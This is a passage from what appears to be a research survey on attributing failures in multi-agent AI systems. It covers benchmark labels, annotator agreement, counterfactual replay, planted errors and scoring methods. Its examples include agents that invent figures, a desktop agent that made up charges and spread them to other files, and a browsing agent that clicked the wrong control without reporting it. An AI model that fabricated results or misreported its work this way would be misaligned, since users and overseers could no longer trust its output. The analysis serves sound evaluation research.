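One of the failures shows both of the first two problems. The agents had to find an entry from August 2015 in NASA's archive of astronomy pictures. They tried scrolling through the archive, then switched to a calendar, and then made two more attempts. During the calendar attempt, the agent in charge told the browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked on something unrelated and did not report that the control was missing. The Who&When label is an earlier step, at which the browsing agent did not scroll to the bottom of the page as instructed.

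The nine cases with several attempts are weaker evidence against the labels than they seem. When a run has several decisive errors, Who&When's rule is to choose the earliest, so an annotator who follows it will choose an error from the first attempt, as in the NASA case. Ma and colleagues have a good argument that this rule discards useful information, but that doesn't show that the annotators misapplied it.

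The seven cases with no clear error are more serious, because they suggest that the labels are wrong. They make up 24% of the 29 failures, but with so few cases, the true rate for failures of this kind could be anywhere from about 12% to 42%. Ma and colleagues also knew the existing labels when they reviewed them, and they don't report how well their reviewers agreed. They were also proposing an alternative to human labels, DoVer, which changes the suspected step and reruns the system to see whether it then succeeds.

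The paper also compares how often two models named the labeled step. GPT-4o, from 2024, named it in 44% of the certain cases and 24% of the uncertain ones. GPT-5, from 2025, named it in 53% and 7%. One sentence in the appendix reverses the comparison, but the figures match the argument in the main text.

GPT-5 matched the uncertain labels less often than GPT-4o did. This fits Ma and colleagues' view that bad labels hold down the scores, since a better attributor should not match those labels more often if they are often wrong. But the uncertain runs may also be harder. At least 11 of the 14 contain more than one attempt, and several are over 100 steps long, so there are many more steps to choose from.

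Some of the cases that annotators were certain about were also unusually easy. According to the case notes, in five of the 15, a content filter blocked a request to the language model at the labeled step, which left an error message that is hard to miss. The agent acting at that step may not have done anything wrong, but Who&When's format requires an agent's name for every failure. Annotators could therefore all agree on a label that blames an agent for something outside its control.

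### Agreement on types of failure

Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for MAST, their list of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. These include repeating a step, ignoring another agent's input and verifying something incorrectly. Three annotators independently labeled 15 traces, in rounds of five.

In the first round, kappa was 0.24. The annotators then discussed their disagreements and revised the list by rewriting, merging, splitting and deleting types. They reached 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. The 0.88 is the average of those last two rounds, so it seems to describe ten traces, not all 15. The average of all three rounds is 0.67.

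This improvement is more convincing than the one among Hofer's physicians because the MAST annotators labeled new traces before discussing them, while the physicians rated the same patients again after discussing them. In a further test on two systems that were not used to develop the list, kappa was 0.79.

However, the same people took part in the training and the later rounds, so they may have learned one another's habits as well as better definitions. A language model that had not taken part in the discussions provides a partial check. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.58 when it was given only the definitions and 0.77 when it was also given worked examples. Much of what the annotators learned therefore seems to be in the written definitions and examples.

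None of this shows that people can agree on which agent caused a failure. An annotator using MAST decides whether each type of failure occurred somewhere in the trace, and can record several. In the market study, two annotators could agree that the checking agent had verified the draft incorrectly without agreeing that this mattered more than the invented figure. The 0.88 measures agreement on which types of failure occurred, but a benchmark like Who&When also requires annotators to identify which mistake caused the failure.

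### Newer datasets

The October 2026 workflow study by Li and colleagues includes a question closer to blame. They collected 1,196 failures from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems, and 397 from research papers. They sorted these by whether the main responsibility lay with the agent, something outside its control (such as a web service that was down), or both.

The agreement figures for the full dataset compare a person with a language model, so they are not evidence about human panels. But a second person labeled 150 of the GitHub failures and 80 of those from papers without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa between the two people was 0.71 for GitHub and 0.79 for the papers on the source of the failure, and ranged from 0.61 to 0.72 on the stage of the work, the ability involved and the exact type of failure. If the GitHub sample had the same mix of answers as the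 full set, a kappa of 0.71 means the two people agreed on the source about 85% of the time.

That is good agreement for a question about responsibility, but the researchers had made the question easier. The annotators had been trained, and like Ergai's coders, they received each fault separately. A language model had split the reports into single faults, and a person had checked the result. In a pilot, before the researchers refined the rules, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Under the final rules, the "mixed" label applies only when both sides clearly contributed or the evidence favors neither, and just ten of the 1,196 GitHub failures received it.

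The categories are also too broad to show which agent was at fault. In the market study, the invented figure and the missed check would both count as failures of agent behavior. Two annotators could both choose that category while one blamed the research agent and the other blamed the checking agent.

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) did have people look for a single step. They collected 619 failed runs by agents that operate a desktop computer, and ten graduate researchers marked the root cause of each, defined as the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have completed the task. In one case, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment profiles and made up charges instead, and the error spread to a saved memo and a draft post in two other programs. Each run had only one agent, so the annotators didn't have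 to decide which agent was to blame.

In their main text, Hu and colleagues report agreement of up to 98.6% and kappas between 0.77 and 0.88 for the annotation as a whole. Besides identifying the root-cause step, the annotators recorded the type of error and when the agent noticed it, and checked each run against its task's scoring criteria. Judging whether a run met those criteria is probably easier than finding where it went wrong, so the range can't be assumed to apply to the root-cause step. TraceElephant's 0.64 remains the clearest figure for agreement on that step.

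The labels seem to contain useful information. Hu and colleagues had agents take over failed runs partway through and try to repair them. Telling an agent only that an error had occurred helped a little. Telling it the labeled step, the program involved and the type of error raised the share of successful repairs by up to 20.3 percentage points, compared with no hint. This supports the labels' validity, although a hint naming a neighboring step in the same program might have helped nearly as much.

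## Replaying failed runs to test the labels

A label that blames the research agent at step 4 implies that the run would have succeeded if the agent had acted correctly there. Developers can often test this by restoring the run to an earlier point, changing one action and letting the run continue, which researchers call counterfactual replay. This provides ground truth that doesn't depend on a panel, so researchers can use it to check how often a panel's labels are right.

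### How replay works

Suppose the firm in the market study wants to know whether the invented 14% caused the failure. A program restarts the run and repeats the recorded actions of steps 1 to 3, checking that each has the same result as before. This restores the files and messages to their state just before step 4. The program then replaces the research agent's action with another, such as leaving the gap open. The same agents then continue on their own, and an automatic check tests whether the new run succeeds.

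Language models choose their words partly at random and may act differently in the same situation, so researchers rerun the continuation repeatedly and record how often it succeeds. They also need to know how often the run would have succeeded without the change. Suppose leaving the gap open leads to success in 60% of reruns. The correction seems to work, but the checking agent may usually catch invented figures and have missed this one by bad luck. In that case, the run might succeed in 50% of reruns even with the 14% in place, and the correction would raise the success rate by only 10 percentage points.

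Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build this comparison into their score:

causal repair = success rate after the replacement action − success rate after the original action

They call the second term a placebo, because the program restores and continues the run in exactly the same way but changes nothing.

Canale and Soulis's benchmark contains 62 failures by AI agents that did simulated office work for an online shop, such as compensating customers for late deliveries. They used only tasks that an agent had failed in at least two of three attempts, and dropped runs that often recovered when restarted. Thirteen language models each read every failed run, chose one step and proposed one replacement action. The program then continued the run five times with the replacement and five times with the original action.

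The best model, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 40 to 63. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. For five of the failures, no model succeeded in any continuation. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which a single action can't fix.

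When the program replayed the original action as a placebo at a randomly chosen step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. The agent succeeded less often when the program did this at the steps the models chose, so subtracting the placebo rate lowered each model's success rate by 2 to 12 points. The subtraction changed the models' ranking, moving DeepSeek V4 Pro from fourth to ninth.

### One failure, several repairs

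In one of the 62 failures, an agent paid a customer several refunds for late deliveries, but its email to the customer did not pass the automatic check. The 13 models proposed these repairs:

| Step changed | Replacement action | Models | Success after replacement | Success after original | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a different email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 43 | Send a different email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
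| 34 | Look up an order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42 | Change the last refund | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

With five reruns per cell, a difference of one or two successes could be chance. Still, changing step 43 and changing step 34 both seem to work. A benchmark that accepted only step 43 would mark models wrong for choosing step 34, even though two of them had found a repair that usually succeeded.

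Scoring by agreement can rank models differently from scoring by repair. Canale and Soulis also labeled each failure with the step that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra matched that label 87% of the time, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth on causal repair. These labels came from language models, so the comparison doesn't show how far a human panel's labels would differ from the repairs.

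Ma and colleagues also found, using their replay method DoVer, that several different changes can each repair the same failure. DoVer divides a run into its separate attempts at the task. For each attempt, a language model guesses the faulty step and rewrites the plan or an instruction there, and the system then continues from that step three times. The new runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on each of two sets of tasks from Who&When, 27.5% on a set of easier questions and 49.0% on math problems with a different agent system. Ma and colleagues did not subtract a placebo success rate, so luck may account for some of these repairs.

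A failed repair is harder to interpret than a successful one, because when a correction at the labeled step doesn't save the run, the label may be right and the agent too weak to use the correction. Ma and colleagues classed 29% to 67% of their tests as inconclusive, depending on the tasks, often because an agent did not carry out the new instruction. In one run, the browsing agent was told to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool for that, so it scrolled down one screen. After the researchers added the tool and improved how the agent read PDF files, DoVer could repair three failures on which it had been inconclusive.

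### Checking a person's labels

Researchers can't directly check the human labels in Who&When by replaying its runs, because the published logs contain the agents' messages but not the saved states needed to restore a run. So Ma and colleagues had to run the tasks again and collect new failures.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested human labels more closely in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restarted a coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed attempts to fix bugs in real software, and measured its chance of success from each point. They defined the decisive step as the one at which that chance fell most. A person with a software engineering background marked the first mistake in 30 of these runs and in ten successful ones, without knowing which had failed.

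The person found no mistake in seven of the failed runs. Of the 23 labels on the others, two were at the largest drop in the agent's chance of success, three came before it and 18 came after it. Ten of those 18 came after the chance of success had fallen below 15%. The researchers had measured the chance of success just before and after ten of the labeled steps, and it did not drop at five of them. For the labels of four language models, the share with no drop was 66%.

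These numbers are weak evidence of how often people are wrong, because they come from only ten labels by one person. With about 16 reruns on each side of a step, only a drop of roughly 30 points or more stands out from chance. The location of the largest drop is also uncertain. In simulations based on the measured results, the full procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time, despite using an average of 276 reruns per failure.

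The test also differs from the annotators' task in Who&When, which was to find the step whose correction would have saved the run. Suppose the research agent invents a figure whenever it can't find one. Its chance of success is then already low before step 4, and inventing the 14% barely lowers it further. A label at step 4 would fail the test, even though leaving the gap open there would have saved the run. The absence of a drop shows that the agent did no worse than it usually does from that point, but its usual behavior may be the problem.

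Shen and colleagues wanted to know when a controller should stop and restart a run, and the drop is the right measure for that. They estimate that restarting at the best measured point would raise the agent's success rate on these tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the point a language model labeled would lower it slightly.

The study's most serious finding for single-step labels is that in 30 of the 47 failures, the largest drop in the agent's chance of success made up less than half of the total drop. The decline was gradual, so even a perfect annotator would have had to choose one of several steps that each contributed to the failure.

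### When the last step is usually the answer

Replay can also test whether a perfect agent could still have finished the task. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) did this in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, using τ-bench. In this benchmark, AI agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, and success depends on the final state of a database. At each point in a failed run, their program checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right database. The decisive step is the one after which this was no longer possible.

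Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. The share was 36% for airline customers and 2% for retail customers. In the other 530 failures, the agent had done nothing irreversible and had stopped too early, often by handing the customer to a human. Naagarajan and Streif label these failures at the point where the agent gave up, at or near the end of the run.

This convention makes the label easy to guess. In three smaller sets of failures from the same benchmark, a rule that always names the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Part of that success is trivial, because some runs had only one step. On 38 failures in which replay confirmed a decisive step, the best rule based only on a step's position was right 44% of the time, compared with 42% expected from random guessing.

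Naagarajan and Streif therefore propose reporting an attributor's gain, which is its accuracy minus that of the best positional rule. The three rules they consider are always naming the first step, always naming the middle one and always naming the last. An attributor that is right 60% of the time has a gain of −7 points where the best rule, naming the last step, is right 67% of the time. None of the methods they tested had a positive gain on the three sets.

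Canale and Soulis cite the range of 67% to 96% as a result about existing benchmarks, which could suggest that human labels have the same flaw. But people did not produce the labels in those three sets, which come from replay and the convention about giving up. The audit also covered three benchmarks with human labels, and positional rules did much worse on them:

| Benchmark with human labels | What people marked | Accuracy of the best positional rule |
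|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built system | The decisive error | 12% |
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | The decisive error | 16% |
| TRAIL | Errors in 143 agent runs | 13% or less |
| ProcessBench | The first error in a math solution | 16–23% |

Even so, the correction changes how some results on human labels look. On Who&When's hand-built system, the best method in the original paper named the right step 8.6% of the time, less often than the last-step rule. On the automatically assembled teams, that method was right 25% of the time, while always naming the second step was right 26% of the time. Later methods do better. The strongest published results are 29% and 52%, gains of 17 and 36 points over the three simple rules, so reading the run clearly helps.

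The share of failures with a decisive step also depends on the setting and the definition. Naagarajan and Streif found a decisive step in 87% of failures on a set of telecom tasks but in only 7.6% of failures by a coding agent. For the coding agent, they counted a failure as still recoverable only if the software passed its tests after they applied the known repair. Under a looser definition, which required only that the repair could still be applied to the code, 52% of the failures were unrecoverable.

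In the market study, a perfect successor could have corrected the 14% at any time before the study went to the client. By this test, the decisive step is therefore sending the study, even though both agents had already made their errors. Under Who&When's rule, it is inventing the figure. Researchers who switch from human labels to replay still have to choose a definition of the decisive step.

### Planting errors

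A benchmark builder can also get known answers by causing the failures. The builder replays the beginning of a run, inserts an error at a chosen step and lets the agents continue. If the run fails, that step is the label, and nobody has to judge which step caused the failure.

Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor to Who&When, has 12,326 labels of this kind, according to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026). Who&When Pro's creators replay the steps before the planted error exactly as they happened. They argue that some earlier methods regenerated the whole run, so the agents could behave differently before the planted error and make their own mistake first.

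Organizers could also test a panel by mixing runs that contain planted errors with ordinary failures and measuring how often reviewers find the planted errors. Finding them reliably would show that reviewers can trace an error to its source, which is only part of their job.

If someone planted the 14% in a market study, for instance, the run would fail only if the checking agent and the analyst both missed it. If either caught it, the run would succeed and be left out of the benchmark. Every planted failure would therefore include at least two lapses that the label doesn't record.

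Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. In most of the failures that Naagarajan and Streif reported, the agent stopped too early, and inserting wrong actions will produce few failures of that kind. An attributor could become very good at finding planted errors and still miss work that an agent left undone.

### Turning repairs into shares

Replay results can also produce percentages. One method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. A party's Shapley value is the average amount its correction adds across every possible order of correcting the parties one at a time.

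In the market study, correcting either agent repairs the run, so whichever correction comes first adds everything and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two possible orders gives the research agent and the checking agent half the blame each. The analyst could be included as a third party, and each would then get a third, but no program can restore a person to an earlier state.

Real replays give success rates, which usually make the shares unequal. Suppose the run succeeds in 10% of reruns with no correction, 80% with only the research agent corrected, 60% with only the checking agent corrected, and 90% with both corrected. Correcting the research agent first adds 70 points and correcting it second adds 30, an average of 50. Correcting the checking agent first adds 50 points and correcting it second adds 10, an average of 30. The two averages sum to the full improvement of 80 points,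 so the research agent's share is 62.5% and the checking agent's is 37.5%.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), uses the same facts differently. Three versions of the case show how the two measures compare:

| Version of the case | Party | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting either agent is enough | Research agent | 1/2 | 1 |
| | Checking agent | 1/2 | 1 |
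| Two research agents invent the same figure and there is no checker | Each research agent | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two research agents invent the same figure and a checker misses it | Each research agent | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| | Checking agent | 2/3 | 1 |

The Shapley value gives each party half in the first two versions, although one correction is enough in the first and both are needed in the second. The degree of responsibility captures this difference. In the third version, rescaling the degrees to sum to 100% gives the checking agent 50% of the responsibility, while the Shapley value gives it 67%. A developer with perfect replay data would still have to choose between these figures.

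Shen and colleagues calculate shares differently, dividing each drop in the chance of success by the chance at the start. Suppose the market study begins with an 80% chance of success. The invented figure lowers it only to 60%, because the checking agent usually catches such figures, and the missed check lowers it to zero. The research agent's share is then 20/80, or 25%, and the checking agent's is 75%. If the checking agent never caught anything, the chance would fall to zero at step 4 and the research agent would get 100%. By this measure, an agent gets a larger share for a failure the more reliably it usually does its job, and no share if it never does it.

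In *Finding Fault* (2012), the psychologists Ro'i Zultan, Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado compared human judgments with measures of this kind. In three experiments, people assigned blame to members of losing teams. A player who had failed got more blame if the team had also needed a teammate who succeeded than if that teammate's success could have substituted for the player's. This fits the idea behind Chockler and Halpern's measure, since the player was closer to changing the result in the first case. But people also considered how many ways the player could have become decisive, while the measure counts only the way that needs the fewest changes.

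*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (2013), by the same three researchers, found that people's judgments depended on whether a player had made a difference to the result and also on how important the player had seemed to the team's success before anyone acted. Replay can estimate the first influence, but the second depends on how people understood each player's role. If a panel gives the checking agent 70% and a Shapley calculation gives it 50%, the panel isn't necessarily wrong, because it may be responding to how much the firm relied on that agent.

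### When the restored run is a different run

All these calculations assume that the program has restored the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states from a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed program, so any difference had to come from the restoration. The restored runs differed from the original continuation in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

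The saved states had looked identical to the originals, but they lacked only the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, which determined when a tool would fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, the restored runs matched the original in all 24 states.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored each state five times, and the five copies always matched one another, even when all five differed from the original. Someone who only compared the copies with one another would have concluded that the method was reliable. Agreement within a human panel can mislead in the same way if its members share a bias. In this experiment the differences never changed the final result of a run, and the researchers did not measure how these differences would affect an agent based on a language model.

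Some researchers check each restoration and discard any that fail. Shen and colleagues could exactly reproduce 70 of the 94 runs they tried. The others printed values that change every time, such as random tokens. Canale and Soulis require every recorded result to match exactly, which is easier in a simulated office than in real software. Discarding runs keeps faulty restorations out of the results, but it leaves out some kinds of failure.

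### Failures that nobody can rerun

The market study would be difficult to replay a year later. The websites the research agent searched would have changed, the company that supplied the language model might have replaced it, and the analyst would remember the case. Crashes and medical injuries are even harder to replay. A simulation of the Tempe crash, for example, could test the car's software but couldn't show what the test driver would have done with a better warning.

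Replay is also little help in explaining failures that happen by chance. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, which made 210 attempts at 70 tasks. It repeatedly failed only three tasks, and when they restarted the failed runs without changing anything, it succeeded in 60% to 80% of the continuations, so none of the three was usable. If better agents fail less predictably, there will be fewer stable failures for replay to explain, although some of the unpredictable ones may still be serious.

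### Repairs and standards

Canale and Soulis state that correcting a step can fix a run even if that step isn't the root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step earns full credit. They write that research into why agents fail would also need labels.

Knowing that a change would repair a run tells us even less about who was at fault. Giving the research agent a report with the correct 3% figure at step 1 would have repaired the market study, but nobody had a duty to supply that report, so its absence was nobody's fault. Conversely, a checking agent that passes a draft without opening any sources has failed at its job even if the draft happens to be correct, but the run succeeds, so there is no failure to replay.

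Replaying a run can still give a panel facts that a single trace lacks. If the checking agent catches the invented figure in 95 of 100 reruns, reviewers know the miss was rare and the firm had good reason to rely on the agent. If it catches the figure in only five, the more important lapse may be the firm's decision to use that agent as a safeguard. Reviewers would still have to decide how reliable a checking agent should be and how much testing the firm should have done before trusting it.

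## Scoring an automated method against a divided panel

When nobody can replay a failure, a panel's labels are often the only answers available for scoring an automated attributor, and some of those labels will be wrong. Wrong labels can lower the attributor's score or, if it makes the same mistakes as the panel, raise it.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose an attributor chooses among K agents. Let a be the probability that it names the right one, and q the probability that the panel's label is right. The attributor matches the label when both are right, or when both are wrong and name the same agent. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, then:

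measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)/(K − 1)

With five agents and labels that are right 80% of the time, a perfect attributor scores only 80%. An attributor that is right 60% of the time scores 50%, with 48 points from matching correct labels and 2 from matching incorrect ones. The 40-point gap in their accuracy therefore shrinks to a 30-point gap in their scores. The better attributor still scores higher, but showing that the gap isn't due to chance takes nearly twice as many failures.

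Researchers rarely know q, the probability that an annotator is right, but they can estimate it from how often annotators agree. If two annotators with the same q seldom make the same mistake, they agree in about q² of cases. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 graduate students labeled failed runs that averaged 156 steps. When two students labeled the same run, they named the same step 40.3% of the time, which suggests that each was right about 63% of the time, assuming each run has one right answer.

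The best method in that paper matched 24.1% of the final labels. If those labels were no better than a single student's, the method's true accuracy would be about 38%, so wrong labels can't explain most of its failures. The final labels are probably better than a single student's, because two experts reviewed the disagreements.

### When the attributor shares the panel's mistakes

Mistakes shared with the panel inflate an attributor's score. Suppose the attributor that is right 60% of the time names the same wrong agent as the panel whenever the panel's label is wrong. It matches the label in the 60% of failures where it is right and in the 20% where the label is wrong, so it scores 80%. A perfect attributor gets the same score, because it disagrees with the label in the 20% of failures where the panel is wrong.

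*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) works out the algebra for two judges and two possible answers. Correlated errors raise agreement because the judges are more often right together and more often wrong together. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time would agree in 68% of cases if their errors were independent, and in 100% if they were always wrong on the same cases.

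Some benchmark builders make shared mistakes more likely by using language models to help with the labels:

- For *SearchAuditor* (2026), a language model first proposed where the error might be, and a single annotator then confirmed, corrected or discarded the proposal.
- For *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators used the results of automated judging as a guide.
- For *ReCast* (2026), three language models voted on the step, and their votes settled 1,112 of the 1,496 labels.

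An attributor built on a similar model may repeat the errors in these labels and get credit for them.

Hindsight could have the same effect. Chen and colleagues found that attributors named the step annotators had labeled in 30% of failures when they had the task's correct answer, and in 26% without it. The answer may have helped them find real mistakes. But if the annotators also knew it, some of the gain could come from attributors and annotators blaming the same steps that look wrong only in hindsight.

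### How uncertain a panel's average is

When a panel divides fault in percentages, its average has a margin of error. Suppose 12 reviewers answer independently and their figures for the checking agent have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the average is 20/√12, or about 6 points, and the 95% interval extends about 13 points on either side. If the average is 45%, an automated method that assigns the agent 55% may be closer than the panel to the average of a much larger panel. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 60 reviewers.

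A fair score doesn't count the panel's random error against the attributor. Suppose an attributor's shares typically differ from the panel's averages by 10 points, which is 100 when squared. The panel's random error accounts for 20²/12, or 33, of that 100. The attributor would therefore differ from a very large panel by about √67, or 8 points.

The standard error comes only from differences between the reviewers, so it doesn't measure bias they share. The interval shows what more reviewers of the same kind would probably conclude from the same file.

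### Choosing what counts as a match

Suppose ten reviewers of the market study each name one culprit. Five choose the research agent, four the checking agent and one the analyst.

A benchmark with one consensus label would list the research agent as the correct answer. An attributor that named the checking agent would score zero, the same as one that named the analyst. If one of the five had chosen the checking agent instead, the label would have changed to the checking agent.

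Scoring against the full distribution of answers avoids this. The attributor gives a probability for each party, and the score adds up the squared differences from the panel's shares, so lower is better:

| Attributor's answer | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% research agent, 40% checking agent, 10% analyst | 0² + 0² + 0² | 0 |
| Certain it was the research agent | 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² | 0.42 |
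| Certain it was the checking agent | 0.5² + 0.6² + 0.1² | 0.62 |
| Certain it was the analyst | 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.9² | 1.22 |

This method needs a large panel. If half of all possible reviewers would blame an agent, the share who blame it in a panel of three has a standard error of 29 percentage points. The method also rewards an attributor for reproducing the panel's mistakes. If the one reviewer who named the analyst had misread the trace, the highest-scoring answer would still put 10% on the analyst.

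Benchmark builders can also hold out one reviewer, score that person's answers against the rest of the panel, and repeat this for each reviewer. The result shows how well a human does at the same task, but an automated method can score higher. With five agents and reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, two reviewers match in 65% of cases, while a method that is always right matches a reviewer in 80%. A method that matched reviewers in 70% of cases would agree with them more than they agree with one another, but it would still be wrong about 13% of the time.

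### MP-Bench's ranking score

In MP-Bench, three experts marked every mistake in each run. For scoring, In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them, leaving out steps that nobody marked. They then run a language model three times on the same trace and rank its answers the same way.

They compare the two orders using normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). Each step in the model's list earns points according to how many experts marked it. The measure divides those points by log₂(position + 1), so they count in full in first place, 63% in second and 50% in third. The score is the total for the first five places divided by the highest possible total.

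Suppose all three experts in the market study mark step 4, two mark step 9 and one marks step 2. Each step earns one point per expert who marked it, multiplied by 0.63 if the model lists it second and 0.5 if third, so the highest possible total is 3 + 2 × 0.63 + 1 × 0.5, or 4.76. A model that lists step 9, then step 4, then a step nobody marked gets 2 + 3 × 0.63, or 3.89, which is 82% of the maximum. If the benchmark had accepted only step 4, the model's first choice would have scored zero. MP-Bench's main results use a version of this score that gives extra weight to steps several experts marked.

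The measure is lenient about false accusations near the end of a list. A model that ranked steps 4, 9 and 2 correctly and then blamed two innocent steps would still get a perfect score. Random lists also do fairly well on short runs:

| Who made the list | Long runs (hand-built system) | Short runs (automatically assembled teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
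| Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore covered 36% of the distance from random to perfect on the long runs and 69% on the short ones.

Partial credit can hide large differences between methods. *Auditing Failure Attribution* gives an example from Aegis, a benchmark where the task is to identify all the faulty agents. Blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of cases, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

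### Did single labels make language models look bad?

Language models had done little better than chance at naming the step responsible for a failure on Who&When, which accepts one step per failure. Yeonjun In and colleagues argue that the benchmark's design caused this, not the models. The models' higher scores on MP-Bench don't establish that, because a ranking score with partial credit is easier to earn than an exact match. Scoring the models' MP-Bench answers against one expert's single label would test this, but the paper doesn't report that result. It also doesn't report how well one expert's list would score against the other two.

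Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, scored four attribution methods on both benchmarks. The methods ranked in the same order on both, for long runs and for short ones. This suggests that single labels were not the main problem. They may have lowered every method's score, but they don't seem to have changed how these four ranked.

Better methods have also raised scores on Who&When without any change to its labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a filter that picks out suspicious steps before a language model reads the trace. With it, their best method identified the labeled step in 31% of the hand-built system's failures and 59% of the others. Both scores are far above those of the best method in the original Who&When paper and of any rule based on a step's position, and slightly above the best results that Naagarajan and Streif audited.

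Missing information also explains some of the early failures. Who&When's logs leave out the agents' inputs. Chen and colleagues tested attributors with and without such material, scoring them against the same single labels, and the attributors did much better with it.

In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five recent language models on benchmarks with single labels. The models named the right step 3% to 22% of the time on Who&When, but 53% to 72% of the time on Who&When Pro, where researchers had planted the errors. So single labels don't always produce low scores, but the runs in Who&When Pro are about a third as long, and planted errors can be easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* reports that a simple classifier found 95% to 100% of the planted errors in the two Who&When Pro systems that record the agent's reasoning, even though it read each step's reasoning separately.

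Planted errors can reverse the ranking of two methods. The same paper tested a word-based classifier on a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures. The classifier beat GPT-4.1 on the planted ones, 66% to 48%, and lost on the natural ones, 20% to 55%.

The design of Who&When lowered scores more by leaving out information than by using single labels. The early methods were also weak.

### Which disagreements to keep

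There is still a good case for keeping the panel's disagreements. A developer who sees that all three experts marked step 4 and two marked step 9 knows to check step 4 first and step 9 next. A single label discards that information. Researchers have increasingly treated disagreement as information in tasks such as detecting hate speech, where people's values differ. Drawing on this research, In and colleagues argue that experts on AI agents also disagree for good reasons, because they expect different strategies from the agents.

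But some disagreement is error. In LongRCA Bench, 38% of pairs of labels were more than 20 steps apart, and a labeler could easily have missed the relevant step in runs that long. When experts reviewed 1,200 runs for the final benchmark, they removed only 60, because of ambiguity they couldn't resolve, invalid labels or weak support. They evidently thought nearly every run had one defensible answer under their rule, although another pair of experts might have chosen different answers.

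Ergai's study of accident causes gives more direct evidence, since about 70% of the disagreement between coders also appeared when the same person answered twice. People sometimes change their standards within two weeks, but carelessness is a more likely explanation for most of the changed answers.

In and colleagues also treat the variation between a model's answers as different perspectives. Their results cast doubt on this. GPT-5.1 scored 0.552 whether the randomness of its answers was set to zero or one, so its score did not depend on varied answers. Most models' scores rose when the researchers combined ten runs instead of three, as would happen if combining runs averaged out random mistakes.

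Organizers could separate errors from differences in standards by letting each reviewer read the others' reasons and privately revise their own answer. If a reviewer stops blaming the checking agent after learning that it opened the sources, the first answer was a mistake and should not count. If the reviewer still thinks the agent should have looked harder, the disagreement is about standards, and the score should allow for it. Some reviewers may give in to the majority, so organizers should keep the original answers too.

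### How to run the panel

Reviewers need to know which question they are answering. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) labels the origin of a failure, meaning the earliest step where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. Who&When labels the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Both labels can be right if the origin comes before the Who&When step, so the 2026 paper counts a real disagreement only when the origin comes after it. Clearer wording probably helps, since the annotators in the study by Cemri and colleagues agreed far more after rewriting their definitions. But no benchmark builder appears to have given the same annotators two versions of the question about the responsible step.

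Reviewers should give their first answers separately, and the organizers should publish how well those answers agreed. Hofer's experiment with physicians supports this, because discussion made partners agree with each other without bringing them much closer to anyone else. Several benchmark builders now publish agreement from before the final labels, including those behind *TrajAudit* (2026) and *CUADebug* (2026):

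| Source | Type of run | Agreement on the step before discussion or review |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | Long runs on several kinds of task | Same step in 40.3% of pairs |
| Chen and colleagues | Research questions and coding | Alpha of 0.64 |
| *TrajAudit* | Coding | Kappa of 0.78 |
| *CUADebug* | Operating a computer | Same step in 85.8% of cases |

Chance agreement is low when a run has many possible steps, so these figures are roughly comparable. They vary so widely that a good result on one benchmark is weak evidence about the labels on another.

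Publishing each person's answers is even better, because other researchers can then check whether a result depends on whose label they use. Zhang, Feng and colleagues did this check on the 294 runs with several labels. They picked one human label per run at random, rescored the methods and repeated this 10,000 times. Their own method came first every time. This was an easy test because their method led by 11 points on the full benchmark. Two methods with similar scores might well have changed places.

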